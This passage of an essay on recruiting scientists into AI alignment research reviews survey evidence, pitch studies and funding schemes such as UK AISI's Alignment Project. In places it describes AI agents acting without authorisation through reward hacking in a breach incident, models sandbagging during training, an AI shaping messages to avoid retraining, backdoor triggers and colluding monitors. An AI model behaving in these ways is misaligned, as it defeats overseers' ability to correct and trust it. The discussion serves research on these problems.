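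They chose two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on people and organisations. Uber's managers could check whether the people in its test cars were watching the road, but they rarely did, and the board cited an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, it cited the driver's overreliance on automation and a system that did a poor job of keeping him engaged.

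Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest for which Netflix released data about its customers' viewing. The exposure of private records led to a lawsuit. They argued that whoever controls a system may knowingly accept harm to other people, and that no amount of work on matching the designer's intentions will prevent that.

Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent \$62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson's developers from getting patient records, so the system relied on published guidelines and journal articles. The US regulator then approved a new drug based on results in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but Watson's recommendations did not change. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use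 it on patients.

Some of these cases are a bad test. Safe exploration concerns an agent that does harm by trying things out to learn, like the robot with its wet mop, and neither car was doing that. Mistaking the side of a white truck for sky looks more like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. The 2016 paper explicitly left privacy to others, so it predictably contains little that applies to Netflix. Watson fits better than Raji and Dobbe allow, since its developers lacked the feedback they needed and used a substitute.

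The crash investigations raise a harder objection, because Uber had a safeguard and neglected it, and none of the five problems covers that. The 2016 paper was about technical research and cannot cover everything, but a recruiter who tells scientists that solving these problems would prevent AI accidents is overselling them.

The Hugging Face incident is a fresh test of both accounts, because nobody chose it to fit either. Its technical side fits the 2016 list very well, since OpenAI names reward hacking, the other problem that Raji and Dobbe left out, as a primary driver. The organisational side fits Raji and Dobbe's account. OpenAI says that an internal team saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*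 (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI already had some warnings that it did not use, and a better detector of reward hacking would have given it one more. How organisations lose track of warnings is therefore worth researching, both to prevent ordinary failures and to reduce catastrophic risk. A scholar of aviation accidents could start on this problem without any view about catastrophe, but nothing in the 2016 list would have prompted a recruiter to contact one.

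## Does leaving catastrophe out of the pitch win over more scientists?

The concrete-problems pitch can win over more scientists only if some researchers who doubt the risk still want more safety research, and if leaving catastrophe out brings some of them into the work. Surveys give a reasonable idea of whether such researchers exist, but it is much harder to find out whether the pitch recruits them.

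### Do doubters want more safety research?

Many scientists seem to support AI safety work when it is described without mentioning catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, and 68% wanted AI safety to get more priority than it had. The survey's definition of safety was broad and did not mention catastrophe. A companion paper on the same survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that respondents appeared optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though these group results don't show how many individuals were both optimistic and in favor of giving safety more priority.

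Other surveys give a lower bound on that number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. It found that 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Even if everyone in the 17% also belonged to the 43%, at least six in ten of the doubters (26% of the sample) did not call safety work a waste.

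The 18 industry respondents were more inclined than the academics or the safety researchers to call the risks overstated, but less inclined than either group to call safety work a waste of time. The sample is tiny, but this fits Critch's claim that companies have their own reasons to pay for reliability.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* gives a similar bound for researchers in natural language processing. In this 2022 survey, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks, should be an important concern for their field. Only 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% agreed that AGI should be an important concern but did not find such a catastrophe plausible.

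Doubters hold a range of views, though. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% called those risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone who has heard a colleague put the chance of doom at 99%, but thinks it is closer to 5%, could sensibly agree with both. A pitch that mentioned catastrophe in measured terms might not put this person off.

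Support for safety research also tends to go with belief in the risk, even if that belief isn't required. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of that year's respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from about half in 2016. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examined the 2022 data and found that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more likely both to want safety research prioritised and to take the existential risk seriously. Thinking about the subject might increase both support and concern, or people who were already worried might think about it more. Either way, a recruiter who never mentions catastrophe might lose one way of building support for the work.

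### Disbelief may not be the main obstacle

The pool of firm doubters has probably shrunk since 2016. AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

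That is about 760 people, in a survey that only a tenth of those invited answered. 80,000 Hours counted only a thousand or so full-time workers in the whole field in 2025, so it is very unlikely that most of the 760 work on alignment. A belief that catastrophe is impossible probably isn't what keeps the rest in their present fields.

These percentages have weaknesses. People who reply to a survey about advanced AI may be unusually interested in it, and a researcher who answers "10%" may have thought about the number only while answering. But a more recent survey also found widespread worry. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews. About 64% of the 103 researchers surveyed found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity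 within five years. That sample is too small to establish a trend.

University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a researcher might give a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. The result also doesn't show how many of the rest would support safety research.

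It should, however, make recruiters of both kinds a little less confident. Alignment and control came up in only 4% of the answers, and unexplained "black box" models in a similar share. The most common worries were malicious use, at 11%, and misuse, at 10%. A recruiter who talks about reward hacking instead of extinction is still raising a subject that few researchers name as their greatest worry, so the technical problem will have to appeal to them because it is interesting, useful or publishable.

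### What researchers like to read

The most direct evidence on framing comes from a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). About 28 researchers, drawn from a random selection of authors at three major machine learning conferences, went through eight introductions to AI safety, which took around three and a half hours in total. They rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the combined ranking, in which the second and third items were roughly tied, as were the fourth and fifth.

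| Rank | Item | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, opening posts of *More is Different for AI* | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on how researchers see present and future AI | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | First, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Seventh |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | First, with Bowman |
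| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment research | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | Third |

Researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers. The two most direct arguments for existential risk, by Cotra and Carlsmith, came last. In written comments, several readers said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns pointed out that people in the effective altruism movement, which has supported much of the work on catastrophic risk, tend to think highly of the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. Recruiters who choose readings by their own taste may therefore pick ones that appeal less to researchers.

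The study can't show whether existential risk put the readers off, because it can't separate framing from several other things that might explain the ranking. If framing was the reason, that would fit a claim by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, two critics of the field's emphasis on catastrophe, that existential framing excludes researchers.

Everyone read the items in the same order. Carlsmith came straight after Steinhardt, the readers' favourite, and may have seemed worse by comparison. Cotra came next, when readers had already spent half an hour on an argument for existential risk. If Gates and Burns had shuffled the order for each reader, these order effects would have roughly cancelled out.

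Readers could also see the authors' names. Carlsmith is a philosopher and Cotra worked for a grantmaker, while Steinhardt, Schulman, Bowman and Russell are AI researchers. A reader might have rated the same argument higher under Russell's name. The items also varied in style, technical detail and format (essay or talk), so no two differed only in whether they mentioned extinction.

With so few readers, small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. A commenter on the study calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The calculation treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. A paired test would have been somewhat more sensitive, but the evidence is still too weak to favor either item.

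The ranking doesn't fit the concrete-problems pitch especially well. Christiano's overview of research directions, about the closest thing on the list to a set of problems to work on, finished sixth, behind Russell's essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Steinhardt's posts compared ways of thinking about future systems, and readers seem to have been quite willing to think about such systems when another machine learning researcher wrote about them.

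### A controlled comparison

Field's survey included a test that avoids two of these difficulties. Before and after reading a short text, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Software assigned each participant at random to one of four texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies
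- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

Each person read only one text, so reading order couldn't matter, and random assignment should have spread sceptics and worriers fairly evenly across the groups. Field found a slight move towards concern after the readings, but it was not statistically significant, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effect. An explicit warning did not make people noticeably more worried or more dismissive.

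The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly split. On the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the five-point scale. For a simple comparison of two groups' averages, the smallest significant difference would be roughly

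$$1.96 \times 1.13 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{22}} \approx 0.67$$

or two thirds of a point. That is a big change to expect from five minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after the text would detect smaller effects, though probably not very small ones.

Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, ahead of the article that avoided existential risk. One respondent dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that tone matters to some people. But a textbook author's sober account of the danger did well with participants in both Field's study and Gates and Burns's. Together, the two studies give slightly more reason to consider who makes the pitch, and how soberly, than to leave out catastrophe.

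Field tested beliefs about AI in general and did not invite anyone to work on a problem, so the *WIRED* article was only a rough stand-in for a pitch about concrete problems. In a 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults by the Social Change Lab, reading about human extinction did less to make people willing to act than reading about any other AI harm. Scientists choosing a research topic may respond differently from these members of the public.

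### What happened when people made the pitch

We have only recruiters' own reports of what happens after an actual pitch. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, counting everything from short chats beside a poster to invited talks. Hobbhahn was a PhD student at the time, and most of the conversations were with other PhD students.

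Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously when he began with extinction. They were more likely to be interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network. He also learned to send papers, because PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously. He found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* among the most useful write-ups, so he was using the first much as Christiano and Brockman had hoped.

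This experience is useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Hobbhahn chose how to open each conversation, judged the reactions himself and gave no tally of how people responded to each opening. His pitch got better over the years while AI systems became more impressive. The professors he met were more dismissive than the students, though he had spoken to only a handful and warned against reading much into it.

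Hobbhahn also mostly postponed the subject of catastrophe rather than avoiding it. He explained in the comments that many of his conversations reached existential risk, but only after half an hour or so. One commenter pointed out that even the poster referred to "catastrophic outcomes". His experience is therefore evidence for starting with the technical problem and raising catastrophe later. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if the recruiter never raises it.

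The technical opening got people interested, but it rarely changed what they worked on. Hobbhahn wrote that even people who agreed that safety was a really big problem, and knew they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". Many asked how they could help, but they were often more interested in describing their existing topic as safety than in changing it substantially. He admitted to having done this himself. (He later guessed that fewer than one person in ten meaningfully changed what they did after such conversations, but by then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society.)

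This kind of relabelling may be a particular risk of the concrete-problems pitch. A recruiter who wants to interest a robotics researcher will look for a safety problem close to robotics. The closer the problem is, the more easily the researcher can decide that she has been doing safety all along. Someone who has heard that the aim is to prevent a catastrophe can at least ask whether her work on robot arms helps with that. Hobbhahn's remedy was to point out relabelling politely when he saw it.

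He thought the students' caution was reasonable. They needed publications, and some feared that other academics would not take safety research seriously. They often cared most about finding a way to combine this research with an academic career. Leaving extinction out of the first conversation may make the work sound more respectable, but it does little about the other drawbacks of changing field.

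Hobbhahn did know of people who had entered AI safety because of their conversations with him, but he didn't say how many, so the rate is unknown. Even if it happens rarely, a few good researchers could easily justify a couple of hundred conversations.

### The interviews that began with the danger

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. These interviews were closer to a risk-first pitch. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. The researchers were split on both.

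Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13, or a little under a quarter, were potentially interested. The share in the whole group is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive.

Among those who weren't interested, some had other priorities or skills. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* adds that some interviewees felt unqualified and others wanted a larger literature. Still others said they would first want to see examples of the problem in current systems. Recruiters had mostly toy examples in 2022, but since July 2026 they have been able to cite the Hugging Face incident.

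These answers are a reason to add concrete problems to a conversation about risk, but they give no particular reason to leave the risk out. The interested researchers wanted a problem they could work on, and some of the uninterested ones wanted evidence from existing systems. But all of them had just heard an argument about danger, and the 13 were still potentially interested.

Gates and colleagues contacted the researchers again five or six months later. About half reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to take some new action at work. Seth Baum had seen a similar gap between agreement and action among his fellow engineers.

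The 15% is somewhat encouraging for the risk-first pitch, since direct talk about danger evidently didn't stop everyone from acting. But comparing it with Hobbhahn's "rarely" can't show which pitch works better. The researchers were reporting to the people who had interviewed them, a new action at work can be much smaller than a new research project, and there was no comparison group. A long private interview is also much more intensive than a few minutes beside a poster.

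### Counting interest and counting recruits

How a recruiter measures success can change which pitch looks better. If he approaches $N$ scientists, a fraction $p$ become interested, and a fraction $q$ of those change their research, he gains $N \times p \times q$ recruits. A rating of a text is at best evidence about $p$. Here are invented numbers for two pitches, each made to 1,000 scientists.

| | Risk-first pitch | Concrete-problems pitch |
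|---|---|---|
| Become interested | 100 | 400 |
| Redescribe their existing work as safety | 5 | 60 |
| Change their research | 10 | 8 |

The concrete-problems pitch drew four times as many interested replies as the risk-first pitch, but it has produced slightly fewer people doing new research, because the few whom the risk-first pitch interested were much more likely to act. Counting papers with "safety" in the title might overstate the concrete-problems pitch's success even more than counting replies does.

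With different invented numbers, the concrete-problems pitch would come out ahead, and it may well be the better one. A pitch can also help by interesting scientists who never move into alignment. Hobbhahn pointed out that these academics still review papers, teach students and make funding decisions, so it matters whether they consider the field reasonable.

The evidence so far is mostly about $p$, and it moderately favours opening with a technical problem. The evidence on $q$ consists of Hobbhahn's impression and the interviewees' own report, which come from different pitches and measure different things. My best guess is that a technical opening makes most academics more receptive, particularly those who know nothing about the field, but that it increases recruitment much less than it increases interest.

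A proper test would randomly assign scientists to one pitch or the other and then track their research. If 2% of scientists changed their research after one pitch and 4% after the other, the test would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses for a single survey. Following the scientists for a year or two would probably be harder, as would having someone who didn't know which pitch each had received judge whether their research had changed or only its description.

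## How have scientists from other fields been brought in on these terms?

Scientists who find an alignment problem interesting still have to decide whether it is worth leaving the work they are known for. Most of the academics Hobbhahn talked to seem to have decided that it wasn't. Some recruiters have therefore tried to state alignment problems in the terms of the scientists' own disciplines.

### What a change of field costs

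Ryan Hill and colleagues studied one drawback of moving into a new research area in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They compared the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those she had cited in her recent work, treating less overlap as a larger pivot. Across millions of papers, those further from their authors' past work had less impact, measured by citations. The same was true for scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

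In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern. The reviewer also wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. Those benefits matter for alignment, where a paper that few people cite could still be useful. But universities count citations when they hire and promote, so a young scientist has good reason to worry about the penalty, whatever causes it.

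Money can compensate for some of this. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much it takes, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a particular disease or method. Myers compared the topics of these targeted calls with scientists' past publications to estimate how far they would move from their earlier work for a given amount of funding. His model accounted for scientists considering who else was likely to apply.

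Myers concluded that the switching costs of science are large. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra \$1 million a year. That implies initial funding of about \$330,000 a year. He called this change in direction a qualitatively small difference. But he also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

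The dollar figure probably doesn't apply to alignment. A biomedical laboratory has equipment and staff to redirect, while a theorist mainly needs time and perhaps a student or two. But theorists have spent years acquiring expertise that is much less useful in a field that doesn't draw on it.

Stating the problem in the terms of the scientist's own discipline lets her keep most of that value. A complexity theorist, who studies how much computation different problems require, can use the proof techniques she already knows and submit the result to the conferences where she already publishes. Reviewers there can tell whether she has done something hard. By Hill and colleagues' measure, she may hardly have pivoted, since she still cites the same journals. Someone else has to translate the problem, but many scientists can use the same translation.

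### An invitation to psychologists

An early example was *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who were then at OpenAI. They were interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a system trained to win will learn to be honest. Whether this works depends partly on the judges, because a skilled debater may be able to exploit their biases.

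Language models in 2019 were too weak to debate anything difficult, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played every part. Two people who knew a subject would argue in front of a judge who didn't, and the researcher would measure how often the judge picked the right answer and whether training judges helped. A psychologist could run these experiments without training a model. Irving and Askell said openly that their concern was the long-term safety of advanced AI, but someone who thought advanced AI was centuries away could still have found the experiments interesting.

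Scientists invited in this way may still not be welcomed. In a reply to Hobbhahn's account of his own conversations, a behavioural scientist described discussing AI safety with 30 to 50 other academics. Many of his colleagues in psychology, anthropology and biology study what people value, so the idea of aligning AI with those values excited them. But when they asked whether alignment researchers would respect their expertise and want to work with them, he had to tell them that this was unlikely, since the field expected everyone to know machine learning first.

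That is one person's experience from some years ago, and a staff member at PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, replied that the fellowship existed to solve this problem. But even when a research question is well stated, a psychologist who moves into alignment to work on it needs people there to read her results. Otherwise she has given up one audience without gaining another.

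### OpenAI's fast grants

In December 2023 OpenAI announced \$10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. "Superalignment" was its word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between \$100,000 and \$2 million, and graduate students could apply for a \$150,000 fellowship. OpenAI said applicants needed no alignment experience and that it was looking for people new to the field. Its suggested topics included interpretability and scalable oversight.

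OpenAI said in the announcement that it was funding the work because superintelligence could arrive within ten years and might pose large risks. Applicants therefore knew its view, but they were applying with a research project and didn't have to share the forecast. The programme did less to support recruits over the long term, since OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024.

### The Alignment Project

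The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body where Irving is now chief scientist, has taken a more systematic approach. In 2025 it described a plan to start with a promising alignment method, sketch a safety case for it, and look for gaps in the argument. A safety case is the full argument a developer would need to show that a system trained with the method was safe. UK AISI expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, and wanted to fund experts in those fields who weren't yet working on alignment.

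The team thought existing problems alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of alignment theorists. It also said that people could understand most of these problems without understanding the whole safety case. Writing for the team in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau said that existing methods were inadequate for scalable oversight "even ignoring deceptive alignment", the worry that a model might only pretend to be aligned. A scientist who finds that worry far-fetched can therefore still work on scalable oversight.

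The money came through the Alignment Project, a fund that opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given about \$12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

In August 2025, Irving also posted an invitation on a forum for users of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) explained that he wanted more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification to work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". He told Lean users that they could help by securing the software on which safety depends or by formalising mathematical safety results. When somebody asked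 why he wanted complexity theorists, he linked to a list of open problems and did not mention catastrophe.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and, in February 2026, announced 60 awards in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. By then other funders had brought total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

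If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, which would not pay for even one year of the extra \$1 million that Myers estimated. Yet hundreds of teams applied. A well-stated problem might make scientists willing to change fields for much less money, but applying for a grant is also far easier than changing one's research, and some applicants already worked on alignment. One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI systems that are safe by design. This grant may be an excellent use of the money, but it doesn't bring anyone in from another field.

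### From an alignment question to a theorem

One question in AI alignment is how to train an AI system to tell the truth about things people can't check. UK AISI's published work shows how this became a problem for complexity theorists.

1. **Choose a method.** UK AISI started with debate.
2. **Write down what would have to be true.** The developer would have to show that training taught the systems to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the systems will behave similarly in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.
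3. **Find a claim that fails.** The game doesn't always reward correct answers. In some debates, a dishonest player can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest player would need exponentially longer to find the flaw.
4. **Repair the method.** In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one player (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) judges how probable each one is. Its inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, the prover's claims will be correct most of the time once both players have settled into their best strategies.
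5. **State what is wrong with the repair.** The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time.

In step 3, if an argument of size $n$ takes $n^2$ steps to write and $2^n$ to refute, then at $n = 50$ the liar needs 2,500 steps and the honest player needs more than a quadrillion. The weakness in step 5 is serious for a similar reason, since nobody can run an exponential-time algorithm on a large problem.

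By step 5, the question looks like ordinary complexity theory, and a theorist could work on it for a year without thinking about extinction. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI says it suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable and invites theorists to prove this or find a counterexample. It also wants natural assumptions under which a faster algorithm would work.

Her theorem wouldn't show that any real system was honest. The proof describes players who have already found their best strategies, but a model might hold back its best moves so that training never reinforces them. The guarantee also allows a small share of errors. A system that is wrong on one question in a thousand makes about 1,000 errors over a million questions. If these fall at random, most will probably do little harm, but a system that can choose where to be wrong could save them all for the questions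 that matter most. UK AISI acknowledges both difficulties and lists ways of preventing held-back moves as a further research problem.

### The same question for economists

For decades, economists have studied how to get useful information from someone with different interests. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* uses that literature to restate the honesty question. One of its starting points is a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who knows the sender wants to sway her.

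In an invented version, the sender is an AI that reviews 100 engineering designs, 30 safe and 70 flawed. Its goal is to get engineers to approve as many as possible. The engineers can't check the designs themselves, but they know how the AI makes its recommendations, and they approve a recommended design if it is at least as likely to be safe as flawed. The AI can recommend all 30 safe designs and 30 flawed ones. The engineers then approve all 60, half of which are flawed, despite knowing how the AI chose them.

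If the engineers raise their standard to 99% confidence, the AI can slip in only about three flawed designs for every 300 safe ones. But the model assumes that the engineers know the AI's policy, which they might not with a real system. UK AISI asks economists how much the results depend on such assumptions, and whether limiting the form of the AI's messages would make it reveal more.

Another complication, which economists rarely face, is that the people receiving the AI's advice can retrain it and so change its goals. If the AI can anticipate this, it may choose its messages partly to avoid retraining.

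Another problem comes from contract theory. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that if an employer doesn't know everything an employee might do, the best contract pays the employee a share of the output. His proof assumes that the employee can't severely harm the employer, for example by sabotage. UK AISI doesn't want to assume this about an AI system, so it asks for the best arrangement when severe harm is possible and preventing it makes the system less useful. An economist can work on this because dropping the assumption is interesting in itself, and an answer would bear fairly directly on catastrophic risk.

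The list contains many other translations, for instance:

| Worry | Problem for researchers | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well until it meets a secret trigger | Find a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently against such triggers but not learned efficiently | Complexity theory |
| A model hides something harmful in one of many acceptable answers | Make it choose at random among equally good answers, or prove that it does | Complexity theory |
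| AI systems that monitor each other collude | Define what it would mean for two models to be independent | Game theory |
| An AI's forecast changes the event it is about | Work out what to reward the forecaster for | Economic theory |

Two of the economists whose work UK AISI cites, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, later won one of the 60 grants. They and their colleagues will use the economics of information and incentives to study how to control AI systems. One of their questions is whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which they can't do with people. This is what the programme was meant to achieve, though Bergemann and Morris may already have been interested before anyone wrote the list.

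### What applicants had to believe

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for judging proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver. None concerns the applicant's views on catastrophic risk. But proposals had to serve the fund's aims and show a clear understanding of the challenge, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines as stopping AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, or designing systems that never attempt them. Scientists who didn't take this danger seriously could still apply, but they would have to write as though it were worth reducing.

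The organisers are open about their own view. On the fund's home page, UK AISI warns that without progress, future systems may operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control". Irving went further in a keynote to the fund's conference in October 2025, which his colleague Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He said it was wise to plan for superintelligence, even for people unsure whether or when it would come. But he added that methods that help only today's systems also count. He wanted alignment researchers to write problems down "in languages of relevant research disciplines" and to state what each formal version leaves out.

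Other audiences heard different reasons. The UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes the AI minister calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", a barrier that alignment research would help remove. On a forum for people already interested in AI safety, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. These reasons are compatible and all public, so this is a fairly candid form of the concrete-problems pitch.

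The grant descriptions vary in how much they mention catastrophe. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes two grants. Benjamin Van Roy will use one to model mathematically how training could produce a misaligned system "that poses catastrophic risk". The other funds a project led by the statistician John Duchi, with colleagues including Van Roy, on the data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences, and its description doesn't mention catastrophe.

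The published results are mostly counts of applications and awards, and they don't show how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment. A researcher's discipline doesn't reliably indicate whether they are new to the field. For example, Simon Marshall, who now works on UK AISI's alignment team, has a doctorate in quantum computing, but he did several AI safety projects while earning it.

The programme's future is also uncertain. UK AISI announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Scientists who have just moved into alignment may need a second grant to stay.

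### Scott Aaronson

Scott Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, best known for his work on quantum computing. For many years he had known people who worried about superintelligence, but he had not joined them. In 2008 he wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. In June 2022 he announced that he would take leave to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety, and he ended up staying for two years.

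Aaronson had not become a convinced pessimist. In a 2023 essay, *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, he jokingly divided people concerned about AI into Orthodox and Reform, and placed himself among the Reform. The Reform group worries about what people will do with AI at least as much as about AI turning on people, and expects to learn a lot about safety by studying existing systems. For years, Aaronson's difficulty with the subject had been much like Ng's. He thought a science needed experiments or mathematics to correct its mistakes, and he couldn't see how AI safety would get either.

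OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about what complexity theory could do for debate. His best-known project there, however, was a watermark for text, a hidden statistical signal showing that a language model wrote it. At each step a model gives every possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$ and then picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random choice with a secret function that uses the preceding words to give each candidate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The model then picks the word with the highest value of

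$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

The text looks the same to someone without the secret key, because each word still comes up with probability $p_i$. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that those for the chosen words are suspiciously high. If two words are equally likely at each step, the model always picks the one with the larger $r$, so the chosen numbers average $2/3$, compared with $1/2$ in text written by a person. Over 200 such choices, the gap is about eight standard errors, which is practically impossible by chance.

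The watermark is elegant, and a good example of what a theorist can do quickly with a well-defined problem. It helps against cheating students, propaganda and impersonation. It has much less to do with catastrophic risk, since it neither makes a model's aims safer nor stops a dangerous action. Aaronson acknowledged that someone could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, and OpenAI did not add it to ChatGPT while he was there.

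### Boaz Barak

In November 2022 Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, argued publicly against takeover scenarios in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, written with Ben Edelman. They expected AI to become extremely powerful, but doubted that a system with long-term goals of its own would outmanoeuvre humanity. They argued that planning far ahead brings less advantage in a chaotic world than in chess, and that people could use AI tools that were superhuman at short-term tasks against such a system.

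Barak joined OpenAI about a year later to work on safety, and Arb Research's review of the field lists him among OpenAI's safety staff. He kept some of his doubts, arguing in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. But he also argued that improvements in AI would not solve the safety problem on their own.

At OpenAI he helped develop deliberative alignment, a method published in December 2024 for teaching a model the text of its safety rules and then training it to reason about them before it answers. The developers first used it mainly to make models better at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, which any company selling a chatbot would want.

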